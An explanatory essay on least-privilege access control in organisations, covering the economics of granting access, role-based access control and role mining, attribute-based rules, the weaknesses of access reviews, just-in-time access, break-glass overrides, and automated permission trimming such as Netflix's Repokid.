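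The model's result is the same when *D* is large. If granting a permission costs $100 a year and refusing it when someone needs it would cost $1 million, the hospital should grant it to anyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of needing it that year. Nearly all of those people would never use it.

A weaker version of this argument applies to ordinary offices. In *Policy Override in Practice*, Bartsch (2012) accepts strict limits where security matters most but says that elsewhere they often make people less productive. If an employee who is refused access will borrow a password anyway, the refusal does not save the firm the full $100.

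These arguments support making access quick to get more strongly than they support leaving it open all the time. A doctor in an emergency needs one patient's record immediately, but that doesn't justify letting the doctor browse every record in the hospital at any time. The control rooms are also a special case, because everyone in them has already been let in and works in sight of colleagues, whereas an employee can usually search a database alone.

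The hospital's own calculation may also be biased. If a nurse reads a neighbour's psychiatric record out of curiosity, most of the harm falls on the neighbour, and the hospital may never hear of it. A hospital that counts only its own losses will therefore grant too much access, for the same reason that the manager does. Ring may have had the same bias, since its customers bore most of the harm when its employees watched their videos.

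Organisations that grant access broadly often plan to catch misuse afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that hospitals tend to log access because they find it hard to write and maintain access rules in advance. But the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million log entries from one records system in a single week. At ten seconds each, checking those entries would take about 280 people working full time for a week. In practice, hospitals mostly looked into complaints and watched the records of famous patients.

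Fabbri and LeFevre proposed having software look for an explanation for each visit to a record, so that people would only need to examine the visits it couldn't explain. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), the software explained over 94% of visits. If the same share applied to the Michigan log, up to 240,000 entries a week would remain unexplained. The software could also find an innocent explanation for some misuse, since a nurse who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity may happen to work on the ward where the neighbour is a patient.

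## Why do roles multiply?

Roles were meant to make least privilege practical by letting an organisation work out the access for each job only once. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), whose NIST paper *Role-Based Access Controls* first described the approach formally, wrote that with roles, minimum privileges for ordinary users "can be easily achieved".

Roles save a lot of work when many people share a job. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each need 50 permissions. Without roles, it must keep 50,000 permissions correct. If the employees fill 20 jobs, the firm can define 20 roles of 50 permissions each and give each employee one role. That takes 2,000 entries, 1,000 to define the roles and 1,000 to assign them. Adding an employee then takes one entry instead of 50.

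*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) claims only that roles made least privilege "assignable". Somebody still has to work out which permissions each job requires.

### Jobs, ranks, offices and clients

If access depends on several characteristics of an employee, the number of possible roles is found by multiplying together the number of values each characteristic can take. Suppose access depends on job, rank and office, and each of the firm's 20 jobs exists at seven ranks in each of seven offices. There are then 20 × 7 × 7 = 980 possible roles. If all of them were in use, the firm would have to keep 49,000 permissions correct inside its roles, plus 1,000 assignments of people to roles, for a total of 50,000 entries, as many as it had without roles.

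The firm can't avoid this by defining 20 job roles, seven rank roles and seven office roles (34 in total) and giving each employee one of each, because a permission combines an operation with a resource. Approving payments for the Leeds office is a single permission, so the firm can't put "approve payments" in one role and "Leeds" in another. It needs a role for payments managers in Leeds.

Companies seldom publish figures on their roles, but *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) gives them for Germany's Dresdner Bank. Until 1990, the bank's administrators set each employee's access by hand in every application. The bank then built a central system in which a role combined an official position, such as clerk or group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. The 65 positions and 368 functions could have produced 23,920 roles,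 but only about 1,300 were in use because many combinations, such as a secretary who sits on the board, did not exist. These roles served about 40,000 users, or one role for every 31 people.

The bank kept the number of roles down partly by not creating separate roles for each branch. When a financial adviser opened the customer records program, it checked the adviser's branch and allowed access only to that branch's accounts. A separate version of every role for each of the bank's roughly 1,000 German branches could have produced 1.3 million roles.

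Dresdner Bank also removed people's roles automatically when they left, because the personnel database updated the system every night. But the low number of roles doesn't show that employees had only the access they needed, because Schaad and colleagues did not compare each role's permissions with the work of the people who held it. Employees could have up to four roles, for example while covering for a sick colleague, and they held the permissions of all four as soon as they logged in. Hundreds of consultants and temporary staff were outside the role system, and administrators gave them access to applications one by one.

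Other banks needed far more roles. One very large retail bank that Sinclair and colleagues interviewed had just spent two years defining 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications, and it expected that reviewing them would take significant ongoing work. At another firm, a team estimated that existing applications would require far more simple roles than the firm had employees.

Restrictions on client accounts can also multiply roles. Sinclair and colleagues describe a business unit that divides its accounts into two sets and forbids anyone who has worked on one set to see the other. Each role might then become three: one for staff who have worked on the first set, one for staff who have worked on the second, and one for staff who have worked on neither. A unit with ten roles could then need 30, even though nobody's job title had changed.

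More recent data suggest that the numbers remain high. In 2024, the software seller Veza reported that the organisations in its data averaged nearly 700 groups per 1,000 users. Dresdner Bank had about 32 roles per 1,000. The comparison is rough, since a group may cover a single folder or application and one person may belong to dozens. Still, choosing the right few from 700 groups is not much easier for an administrator than choosing individual permissions.

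Organisations can save some work by building roles out of other roles. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, a doctor inherits all of an intern's permissions. Inheritance reduces repetition but not the number of roles, and it may give senior staff permissions they don't need. Schaad and colleagues give the example of a software company where a project manager who inherits a senior programmer's access could ship code before the programmer has approved it. Dresdner Bank did not use inheritance, and Schaad and colleagues thought that rules against such conflicts would severely restrict its use there.

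### Finding roles in existing permissions

Instead of interviewing staff about their work, an organisation can look for roles in the permissions people already have. This is role mining. In its basic form, the task is to find the smallest set of roles that reproduces everyone's current permissions exactly. If *H*(*u*) is the set of permissions that user *u* holds, then the roles assigned to *u* must satisfy

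*H*(*u*) = *r*₁ ∪ *r*₂ ∪ … ∪ *r*ₖ

so that together they give the user every permission in *H*(*u*) and no others. Take four people in a payments office:

| | Read invoices | Create payments | Read ledger | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clerk | yes | yes | – | – |
| Ben, senior clerk | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Cal, bookkeeper | yes | – | yes | – |
| Dee, manager | yes | yes | – | yes |

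Dee used to be a clerk and no longer needs to create payments, but nobody removed the permission.

Three roles are enough to reproduce this table. A clerk role lets Ana, Ben and Dee read invoices and create payments. A ledger role lets Ben and Cal read invoices and the ledger. A third role lets Dee approve payments. Two roles would be too few, because Ana, Cal and Dee each need a different one. Ana's role for creating payments can't include ledger or approval access, Cal's role for reading the ledger can't include payment access, and Dee's role for approving payments can't be one that Ana or Cal has.

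Four permissions allow only 15 possible roles, but 40 allow more than a trillion. The choices also affect one another, because the best permissions for one role depend on what the others cover. It is easy to check that a proposed set of roles reproduces the table but much harder to show that no smaller set would. Tripunitara (2024) explains in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* that finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Researchers proved this by relating it to the older problem of finding the fewest sets that can be combined to make every set in a given collection. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no quick method can find the minimum in every case, or even guarantee a number of roles close to it.

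In practice, many cases are easier. Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008), in *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*, found the exact minimum number of roles for all nine of their datasets, in at most half an hour each. Their method repeatedly sets aside permissions that can be covered without adding another role. In the example, Ben holds every permission Ana holds, so any role that lets Ana create payments can also be given to Ben. The method can therefore ignore Ben's permission to create payments until the end.

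Tripunitara tried the same simplification on 37 newer test cases, and a substantial part of the problem remained in 34 of them. One case had only 1,082 permissions assigned to users, but a standard solver could not solve it in a day. Ene and colleagues had solved a case with 185,294. Tripunitara's method found the exact minimum number of roles for more than half of the new cases.

Even the smallest possible set of roles may not be much help. Some of Ene and colleagues' results were:

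| Source of the permissions | Users | Permissions | Fewest roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard's business partners, Americas | 3,485 | 10,127 | 398 |
| Hewlett-Packard's business partners, Europe, Middle East and Africa | 35 | 3,046 | 34 |
| A Hewlett-Packard customer | 10,021 | 277 | 276 |

The European data had almost one role per person. The customer had few roles for its 10,021 users, but it had almost one role per permission, so the roles did very little to group permissions. About four-fifths of the roles in the Americas data had only one member. The partners were users at outside companies who connected to Hewlett-Packard's network, and their needs may vary more than employees' needs.

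Ene and colleagues' biggest obstacle was that customers refused to use roles they could not understand. Sinclair and colleagues had a similar worry about software that groups people only by shared permissions. If a group does not correspond to a job, nobody can say who should get a new permission or which role a new employee should have.

### How mining preserves excess access

Role mining also treats every existing permission as correct. *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for learning AI agents' roles from their tasks, points out that the method fits the historical record without checking whether anyone needs the permissions in it. The table of current permissions records *H*, what people hold, and role mining reproduces it exactly, including the excess.

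Dee's old permission to create payments shows how this can make matters worse. A role-mining program could give her the clerk role plus a role containing only "approve payments". Or it could give her a single role that lets her read invoices, create payments and approve them. Both solutions use three roles, so minimizing the number of roles doesn't favor either. Tripunitara proves that a program can consider only roles that are as large as the data allow without increasing the number of roles needed, and this shortcut would select the second solution. The company would probably name the new role "payments manager", and later managers would get Dee's leftover permission with it, just as if the company had copied her access.

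Some researchers therefore let the roles differ slightly from the existing permissions. The program can then find the fewest roles that reproduce the table with at most a set number of differences. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* argues that because mistakes in the permissions are always possible, requiring the roles to match them exactly would make things worse.

A program can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual need. If it is allowed to change one cell in the example, it can reduce the number of roles to two, but only by removing Dee's permission to approve payments. That permission looks like an error because nobody else has it, but it is the one she needs as a manager. The program keeps her permission to create payments, which she should have lost, because the clerks have it too.

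### Fewer roles or fewer over-grants

Suppose the company corrects Dee's access before designing any roles, so it knows exactly what each of the four people needs. It still has to choose how many roles to maintain. The table below gives the fewest possible over-grants for each number of roles, given that everyone must have the access they need. The entries to maintain are the permissions listed in the roles plus the assignments of people to roles.

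| Number of roles | What they allow | Over-grants | Entries to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone can do everything | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben and Cal share one role; Dee has her own | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | Clerk, ledger and manager roles; Ben has two of them | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | One role per person | 0 | 13 |

With one role, anyone can create a payment and approve it. With two, Ana can read the ledger and Cal can create payments, although neither needs to. Three roles give each person exactly the permissions they need, but take more upkeep than the nine entries required to assign those permissions directly.

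Roles work much better when many people have identical needs. With 100 people in each of the four positions, four roles would take 409 entries, compared with 900 without roles, still with no over-grants. But if a few of the 100 clerks need an extra permission, the company can either create another role for them or add the permission to the role all the clerks share. Another role creates work that someone will notice, whereas the over-grants from expanding the shared role are unlikely to bring complaints.

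### Have roles been worth the cost?

The best evidence in favour of roles is *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a study prepared for NIST (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010). It estimated that roles saved American organisations $11 billion between 1994 and 2009 and cost $5 billion to introduce, a net benefit of $6 billion. Of the surveyed organisations that used roles, 84% said roles had made access rules more efficient to maintain.

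About 80% of the savings came from this easier maintenance, and most of the rest came from new employees getting access sooner. For a financial firm with 10,000 employees, the study estimated that introducing roles would cost $2.4 million and save $1.4 million a year, so the firm would recover its costs in less than two years. Over 80% of the cost was staff time, mainly for deciding which permissions and people belonged in which roles.

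NIST had helped invent role-based access control, and the study was partly meant to assess the return on NIST's spending. The participating organisations employed about 2 million people, but organisations whose projects had gone well may have been more willing to answer. A larger limitation is that the study measured hours saved but did not quantify any improvement in security. A company that gave everyone the same very broad role would also save many hours of administration, so although the $6 billion is good evidence that roles save money, it is weak evidence that they reduce excess access.

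Roles also covered only part of most organisations' access. The security writer Schneier wrote in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) that most organisations did not use roles at all. O'Connor and Loomis, however, estimated that roles controlled at least some permissions for 41% of employees at larger organisations that year. Roles were the main way of managing access for 56% of personnel systems but only 20% of web services. Some respondents said that roles did not suit certain combinations of people, systems and work.

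*Navigating the Identity Crisis* (Buckler, 2026) reports a survey of 135 IT decision makers and practitioners, conducted for Omada, which sells access management software. Over 93% of respondents called role-based access control important, but 47% named the complexity of roles as their biggest difficulty in separating duties.

Zilla Security (2025), another seller, announced that 90% of organisations were "unable to accurately define and maintain roles", based on a survey of 300 managers. CyberArk, which bought Zilla, describes the same result in its *2025 State of IGA Survey Report* (2025) by saying that 90% "struggle with managing roles". That claim is much weaker, since a company can struggle with its roles and still get them right. Zilla had a reason to prefer the stronger wording, because its product was meant to replace defining roles by hand.

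### Do rules based on attributes solve the problem?

The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) warns that roles will multiply uncontrollably if an organisation bases all its access decisions on them. The main alternative is attribute-based access control, in which each request is decided by applying rules to facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let an employee approve a payment if the employee is a payments manager and the payment belongs to their office.

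This one rule replaces seven roles in a firm with seven offices, and the firm can open an eighth without changing the rule. Dresdner Bank used the same idea when it checked the adviser's branch separately from the role. Attributes can also express limits that would otherwise each need a separate role, such as the largest contract an employee may sign. The bank's system lacked such limits, and the bank wanted them in the replacement it was developing.

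Using attributes stops roles from multiplying only where access follows a pattern. Suppose managers in Leeds can also issue refunds, managers in York can approve payments only up to £10,000, and one client bars staff below a certain rank from seeing its invoices. Each exception needs another rule or another condition in an existing one. If all 980 combinations of job, rank and office required different access, the firm would have to describe 980 sets of permissions whether it used roles or rules.

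Rules also depend on correct information about employees. If the personnel database lists someone under their old office, every rule that uses the office will give them the wrong access. Rules save the firm from updating thousands of permissions after a transfer, but somebody still has to record it. Rules can't account for temporary duties that nobody records, such as covering for a colleague.

Attribute-based rules can also make it harder to see who has access to what. A role comes with a list of its members and permissions. Under attribute-based rules, an auditor has to test every relevant rule against an employee's attributes to find out what that employee can do, and the answer may change when any of those attributes does. In O'Connor and Loomis's 2010 survey, attributes were the main method of control in only 2% to 9% of cases, depending on the type of system.

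Researchers have also tried to generate the rules automatically. Sanders and Yue built their policies from past logs, and *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) aims to produce rules that people can understand. A readable rule is easier for a manager to question, but it can still preserve excess access. If every manager in the log created payments because they had all kept the access they had as clerks, a program could reasonably infer that managers may create payments, and the rule would apply to every manager the company hired afterwards.

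## Why do access reviews leave excess access in place?

Organisations rely on access reviews to remove the excess permissions that copied accounts, job changes and badly fitting roles leave behind. Reviewers approve most of what they see, partly because they can't tell which permissions people need and partly because wrongly withdrawing a permission causes them more trouble than wrongly approving one. At one large European company, reviewers withdrew only 1.2% of the permissions on their lists.

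Many organisations have to hold access reviews. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) traces the requirement to rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, and the Basel III banking standards.

A review begins with a snapshot of who holds which permission on a certain date. Software splits the snapshot into lists and sends each one to a reviewer, usually a line manager or the owner of an application. *From Access Reviews to Decision Governance*, published by IDPro, an association of identity management professionals, describes managers receiving such a list every quarter and deciding for each line whether the person should still have the access. Administrators then remove any access the managers rejected, and the organisation keeps a record of the decisions for its auditors.

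Even perfect reviews leave some excess access in place, because permissions can become unneeded between reviews. If this happens at random times, an annual review would leave unneeded permissions in place for an average of six months.

### The investment bank's review

When Sinclair and colleagues visited the investment bank they studied, its staff were finishing a review of every application covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees voluntarily gave up 15% of their applications in that review, and most people's permissions fell by 30–50% in all. The voluntary cuts were larger than the security staff had expected. Employees knew that their managers would check the same list next, so giving something up could only make them look good.

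The cuts also removed access that many people needed. The bank had asked the owner of each application to describe its permissions in plain language, but some descriptions were unclear or missing. Sinclair and colleagues found that some employees did not know that the green button on their screen opened the application named in the review.

Hidden dependencies caused mistakes even where the descriptions were clear. Suppose that whenever the payments clerk creates a payment, the payments program uses her access to a separate supplier system to look up bank details. She never opens the supplier system, so she gives up her access to it, and her next payment fails. The descriptions of both permissions could be accurate and still not mention this dependency.

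The bank also changed faster than its staff could review it. The structure of one 3,000-person business group changed 1,000 times during the review. Staff worked from a snapshot and updated it only a few times, because keeping it current would have left reviewers no time to review. A manager could therefore confirm permissions for someone who had already moved to another team.

Afterwards, the bank could not tell how much safer it was. Some business units had taken little part, and an employee pointed out that cutting Alice's permissions by twice as much as Bob's did not necessarily reduce her risk by twice as much. No one measured how many of the remaining permissions were excess.

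### Three thousand decisions

Employees at the bank had hundreds of permissions each. A manager with ten staff who each hold 300 permissions has 3,000 to review. At ten seconds each, that takes eight hours and twenty minutes. If the manager also asks about one permission in ten, at two minutes each, the review takes another ten hours. If the company reviews access every quarter, each such manager would spend more than 70 hours a year on it.

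Organisations can shorten the lists managers review. Baumer and colleagues suggest reviewing only new or changed permissions, or grouping decisions so that a manager can withdraw all of a leaver's access at once. *Frictionless yet secure*, a guide by the software seller Atos, recommends reviewing risky access more often than the rest.

But workload can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers also approve nearly everything when their lists are short. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) includes a study of a quarterly review at a telecommunications company, where 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions, or about 84 each. At ten seconds per decision, the average reviewer would have needed 14 minutes, though some must have had much longer lists. The reviewers approved 93.9% of the permissions, withdrew 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

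Some of the approvals were wrong. The researchers wrote a program to find suspicious ones and ran it on about 35,000 approvals for one large application. It flagged 33, and experts at the two companies involved in the research confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers set the program to report only a few very likely errors, so 30 is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the error rate.

Four of the 33 involved two employees who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and withdrew the permissions on the manager's own list, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved the other four. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

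### Is 1.2% too few?

In *From Research to Practice*, Baumer (2026) compares the 1.2% with an expected excess of about 22.8% of permissions, and calls reviews highly inefficient. The 22.8% is the average guess of ten experts about medium and large organisations in general, not an estimate for this company.

The company also reviewed access every quarter, so earlier reviews might already have removed most of the excess. Suppose that 1.2% of permissions become unneeded between one review and the next. Perfect reviewers would withdraw that 1.2% and leave no excess. If 22.8% of permissions were excess, reviewers who caught only one in nineteen of those would also withdraw 1.2%, and the same amount of new excess would replace it by the next review.

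A steady 1.2% could therefore come from an almost perfect review or an almost useless one. If the total is stable, the figure indicates how quickly new excess appears, but not how much remains. The bank's much larger cuts don't prove that its reviewers were better, since those reviewers may have been removing access that had accumulated over years.

A company could test how careful its reviewers are by including in a review some permissions it knows are unneeded, such as those of an employee who recently left, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Projects that pay many people to label data for machine learning test their workers in a similar way. Kern knew of no research outside the dissertation on judging whether completed review decisions were correct.

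### Why approving is the safe choice

Managers hear about wrong refusals much sooner than wrong approvals, both in reviews and when they first grant access. Baumer and colleagues add that a manager is solely responsible for a wrong withdrawal but shares the blame for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same permission in earlier reviews.

Suppose a manager is 90% sure that each of 30 permissions is unneeded. Withdrawing them all would, on average, remove 27 excess permissions and three needed ones, and each of those three mistakes would interrupt somebody's work. Approving them all would leave the 27 in place, and nobody would complain. A permission that has been approved in several reviews also looks as though somebody once had a good reason for it.

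Employers can more easily make managers finish a review than think about it. One consultant told Baumer and colleagues about companies that threaten to tell a manager's boss if the review isn't finished within 14 days. An expert at an insurance company recalled requiring a written note for each permission, until one user got past the check by entering question marks every time.

Auditors also find completion much easier to check than accuracy. They can check the records to see whether reviewers decided on every line and whether administrators removed the withdrawn permissions. To judge whether a decision was right, they would need a reliable record of what the employee's work requires, which employers seldom have. At the investment bank, participation was high enough to satisfy the audit requirements, even though the bank could not estimate the effect on its risk.

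Sinclair and Smith heard a similar story, off the record, from a security professional at a large financial institution. Government auditors asked her team the questions it expected and ticked the boxes on their checklists. She was delighted until she realised they were asking the same easy questions at the banks where she kept her own money. She wanted to tell them what they should be asking, but kept quiet because her employer had no good answers either. The audit covered data security in general, but auditors who use a checklist for access reviews would miss wrong approvals in the same way.

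Pressure to complete reviews can lead organisations to hold more of them. Baumer and colleagues say that most organisations need only one a year, but some hold one every quarter, hoping to avoid a failure caused by lack of participation. Managers then have more lists to review and may have less time for each.

### How accurate are reviewers?

Researchers can measure accuracy in an experiment, where they decide in advance which permissions are excessive. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, tested whether a better display would help. Their interviews suggested that reviewers need to know about a person's job and the history of their access as well as the permissions themselves. The researchers designed an interface called AuthzMap with this in mind and compared it with two commercial systems in a study of 340 people. (The number is 430 in Jaferian's thesis,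 *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* (2014).)

AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of the seven tasks, evidently because its clearer display helped them decide sooner. But it made them more accurate in only one task, and less accurate in another. Baumer's later research, by contrast, tested identity grids, which lay out people and permissions in a table. The grids made decisions more accurate and consistent, but reviewers needed more time and mental effort.

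Baumer and colleagues' 2024 experiment gives a clearer picture of the mistakes. They asked 102 students, mostly from business computing and IT security, to review the access of an invented marketing department. A one-page description explained what each of its three teams did. The students had 160 permissions to judge, of which exactly half were excessive. For one group the software selected nothing in advance, for another it preselected "approve" on every line, and for the third it preselected "withdraw". The last two columns of this table follow from the averages the researchers published:

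| Preselected answer | Average time | Excess permissions kept, out of 80 | Needed permissions withdrawn, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 20 | 8 |
| Approve | 19 minutes | 21 | 7 |
| Withdraw | 21 minutes | 16 | 13 |

When no answer was preselected, students took about ten seconds per decision and kept a quarter of the excess permissions. They had all the information they needed, and no colleague would complain if they withdrew something. Managers in a real review usually know less and risk complaints from colleagues, so they probably keep a larger share.

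Preselecting "withdraw" led students to withdraw more permissions, but about half of the additional withdrawals removed permissions the staff needed. Overall, these students were not significantly more or less accurate than the other groups.

Wrongly withdrawn permissions would be a serious problem in a real department. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 permissions on the manager's list are excess, and the manager is as accurate as the students who had no preselected answer. The review would remove 450 excess permissions and leave 150. It would also remove about 240 permissions that people need, or 24 for each employee. After one review like that, a manager has good reason to approve more permissions next time.

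### Fatigue and rubber-stamping

Sellers of review software often say that tired managers rubber-stamp access, approving everything without looking. Oleria's *Run access reviews on usage, peer, and HR evidence*, a product page, states that 73% of organisations rely mainly on manual reviews, "resulting in rubber-stamped approvals". That figure comes from Zilla Security's 2025 survey and doesn't measure how carefully the manual reviews were done.

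The experimental evidence on fatigue is limited. In Baumer and colleagues' study, students who took longer reported more frustration and mental effort but were neither more nor less accurate. This is evidence that long reviews are unpleasant, but not that people approve more as they tire. A session of 20 or 30 minutes may be too short to test that, and managers with 3,000 decisions to make might well behave differently.

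There is slightly more evidence on carelessness. One of the 102 students approved everything and another withdrew everything, each following the preselected answer. The six who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% on the study's measure of accuracy, against 91% for all participants. Approving everything would have scored 87%, so the hurried reviews were on average less accurate than no review. Six people are too few to establish how common this is, but an employer could reasonably ask someone else to check reviews completed implausibly fast.

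Baumer and Kern worked for Nexis, a company that sells access review software, and the students used its product. The company had an interest in showing that reviews go badly, but it also published results in which its preselected answers did not improve accuracy.

### Do automated recommendations help?

Review software increasingly advises reviewers. Okta's *Access Certification Helping Reviewers Decide whether to Approve or Revoke Access* describes a product that shows when someone last used an application and when their access to it was last reviewed. Other software, according to Atos, recommends "Approve" or "Revoke" based on past access, the person's role and an estimate of risk. Software that bases its advice on recent use will tend to recommend revoking permissions that people need only rarely.

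Advice based on past decisions tends to favor approval. Kern and colleagues found this when they built a program to detect wrong approvals. The program trains a model of each reviewer on that person's decisions, then checks a decision by taking a vote among the models of all the other reviewers. In the first version, the models voted to approve almost everything because nearly all the decisions they had been trained on were approvals. Many were also voting on departments and applications that their reviewers had never dealt with. Kern and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. Without such a correction, a program trained on careless approvals will recommend more of them, much as role mining preserves old excess access.

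Good suggestions would help only if reviewers followed them. Baumer and colleagues estimated the effect of suggestions by regrouping their students' decisions. Students made the equivalent of 23 mistakes in 160 decisions when the preselected answer was correct, 28 when nothing was preselected, and 34 when the preselected answer was wrong. Even perfect suggestions would have prevented only about a fifth of the mistakes. But the students had little reason to trust the suggestions, because the software had preselected the same answer on every line without explanation.

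Explaining an access decision can change many people's minds. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* examined cases in which people disagreed with a large language model about whether to allow access. After reading the model's reasons, about 49% came to agree with it, and about 60% did when the model had been stricter. This is promising for access reviews, where reviewers usually err by approving too much. But the participants were deciding on permissions as users, so they did not have to take access away from a colleague.

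*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reports that the model chose correctly in 79% to 99% of cases, but that figure depends partly on whether people who had disagreed with the model changed their minds. A wrong recommendation with a convincing explanation could therefore raise the model's score.

Recommendations also make it less clear who is responsible for the decision. Baumer and colleagues argue that when overloaded managers simply accept the recommended answers, whoever designed the recommendations shares responsibility for the result. The audit record would still show only that the manager approved the access.

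## Have temporary access and automatic trimming worked?

Automatic trimming works well for software but poorly for people, unless they can quickly regain a permission they turn out to need. Temporary access would let them do this, but few organisations have made most of their powerful access temporary. Researchers have also proposed giving employees a limited budget to spend on access, though one group of designers doubted that people would use it well.

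### Temporary access

With just-in-time access, an employee requests access and loses it after perhaps an hour, but a manager or a program still has to approve the request. Parkinson and colleagues describe products that approve some requests automatically, send others to a person and refuse the rest, depending on the role or how sensitive the access is.

Automatic expiry removes access that people would otherwise forget to revoke. For example, an employee who covers for a colleague loses the extra permissions on the end date.

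Temporary access also shortens the time in which someone could misuse a permission. If the payments clerk needs to issue refunds for one hour every two years, standing access leaves that permission open for 17,520 hours, and temporary access leaves it open for one. The benefit is smaller if an intruder who has her password can also request access. A system that approves every request automatically would delay the intruder by only a few minutes, although it would record the unusual request.

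The cost of temporary access depends on how often people have to request it. In the earlier model, an employee without a permission lost four hours of work, worth $320. If she can get the permission in five minutes, the delay costs about $7. Suppose standing access would cost the firm $100 a year in risk, and temporary access removes nearly all of that risk. Temporary access is then cheaper if she needs the permission fewer than about 15 times a year. If she needs it five times a day, her requests will take more than 90 hours a year and cost over $7,000.

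Few organisations have made much use of temporary access. For CyberArk's *New Study* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 500 people in US technology jobs in November 2025. 1% said their organisation had fully adopted just-in-time access for privileged accounts, such as those of administrators, and 91% said at least half of their organisation's privileged access was always on.

CyberArk sells just-in-time access, so a low figure helps its business. One per cent of 500 is about five people, and a company that had converted every system but one would not count as "fully" converted. The 91% is more informative, because it means that at most 9% of respondents worked for organisations where most privileged access was temporary. Ordinary access, like the payments clerk's, is probably standing even more often, since the case for time limits is strongest for powerful accounts.

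The survey gives only hints about the reasons. It found that 63% of respondents admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster, and those employees are unlikely to welcome another request form. Many respondents also seem satisfied with their current approach to privileged access, since 76% said it was ready for AI and the cloud. At least two-thirds of all respondents must have said this while also reporting that half or more of their privileged access was always on.

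### Access first, questions later

Emergency override, known in hospitals as "breaking the glass", removes the approval step. A doctor can get access without waiting, even for a need that no administrator foresaw, but the hospital has to check afterwards whether each override was justified.

*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites figures from Rostad's research on eight Norwegian hospitals. Staff overrode the access rules for 17% of all record openings, and 74% of staff had permission to do so. Over one month, they overrode the rules at least once for 54% of active records.

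An override is a useful warning only if it is rare. At a rate of 17%, a log of 4 million entries a week, like the one from Michigan, would contain 680,000 overrides. Checking only those, at ten seconds each, would still be full-time work for nearly 50 people. If staff overrode the rules once in every thousand openings, one person could check the week's 4,000 overrides in about 11 hours.

When there are too many overrides to check, a doctor who can override the rules at any time has close to standing access to every record. Even a perfect audit of overrides would miss a nurse who looks up a neighbour's record using her ordinary permissions.

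### Trimming what nobody uses

Trimming by use lets people and programs keep their access until a log shows that they have stopped using it. Automatic trimming removes this unused access even though nobody complains about having it, and anyone who still needs it has to say so.

The best-known example comes from Netflix. Netflix security engineer McPeak (2018) explained in the talk *Least Privilege* that developers write wildcards into their policies because they are rewarded for releasing products quickly. AWS's *Least Privilege Review*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, also attributes many broad permissions to a lack of effort in writing narrower ones. McPeak added that applications had become too complex and changed too quickly for security staff to work out each one's needs by hand.

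Netflix built a free program called Repokid, which trims the permissions of applications in Amazon's cloud. It starts with Access Advisor, an Amazon tool that reports when an application last used each cloud service, such as file storage or email. According to Netflix's *Repokid* documentation, the program then deletes permissions for unused services from the application's policy. An abandoned application ends up with no permissions. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that Repokid also uses CloudTrail, Amazon's log of individual operations, and restores the deleted permissions if it detects a failure.

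How much automatic trimming can remove depends on the level of detail in the log. Suppose an application is allowed to perform every operation in Amazon's file storage, email and database services, but only ever reads and writes files. Access Advisor would show that it does not use email or databases, and Repokid could remove its access to both. The application would keep all 106 file storage operations, including deletion, because it does use file storage. Cutting the 106 to the two it uses requires a log of individual operations.

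Amazon's own tool, IAM Access Analyzer, can instead write a new policy from the operations recorded in CloudTrail. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warned that CloudTrail did not record many operations, so a policy built this way could lack vital permissions. Monitoring for longer would not have helped, because CloudTrail would never have recorded those operations.

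Access Analyzer can also list unused permissions for someone to remove. The customer chooses how many days, from 1 to 365, a permission must go unused before Access Analyzer lists it, according to *Least privilege IAM without blocking your team*, a guide by the consultancy Private DevOps.

When a program removes unused permissions, how quickly the employer can restore them matters much more than how long the program waits before removing them. Suppose an employee has ten permissions, each of which she needs once every two years on average. If the program removes any permission she has not used for 90 days, she will find one missing about 4.4 times a year. If it waits a full year, this falls only to about three. At the 90-day setting, the interruptions cost about $30 a year if restoring each permission takes five minutes, and about $1,400 if it takes four hours.

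Trimming is easier with software because programs behave much more regularly than people, as Sanders and Yue found. Failures are also easier to interpret. If an application running familiar code suddenly loses access to a file, the trimming was probably wrong, and a program can safely restore the access. But an employee who tries to open a file she has not touched for a year may need it or may be prying.

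Even software with a steady routine uses some permissions only rarely. A backup program, for example, might restore files only after a disaster. Trimming would remove its permission to do so after months without use, and engineers would discover the mistake during the next emergency.

McPeak said that Netflix's approach produced least-privilege policies without slowing developers down, but gave no count of permissions removed or applications broken. Other companies have been slow to follow. In Microsoft's 2024 data, six years after McPeak's talk, programs used only 3% of their permissions, and the automated jobs that build software often have too much access as well. This may be partly because an engineer who turns on trimming will take the blame if it breaks a product but get little credit for preventing a break-in.

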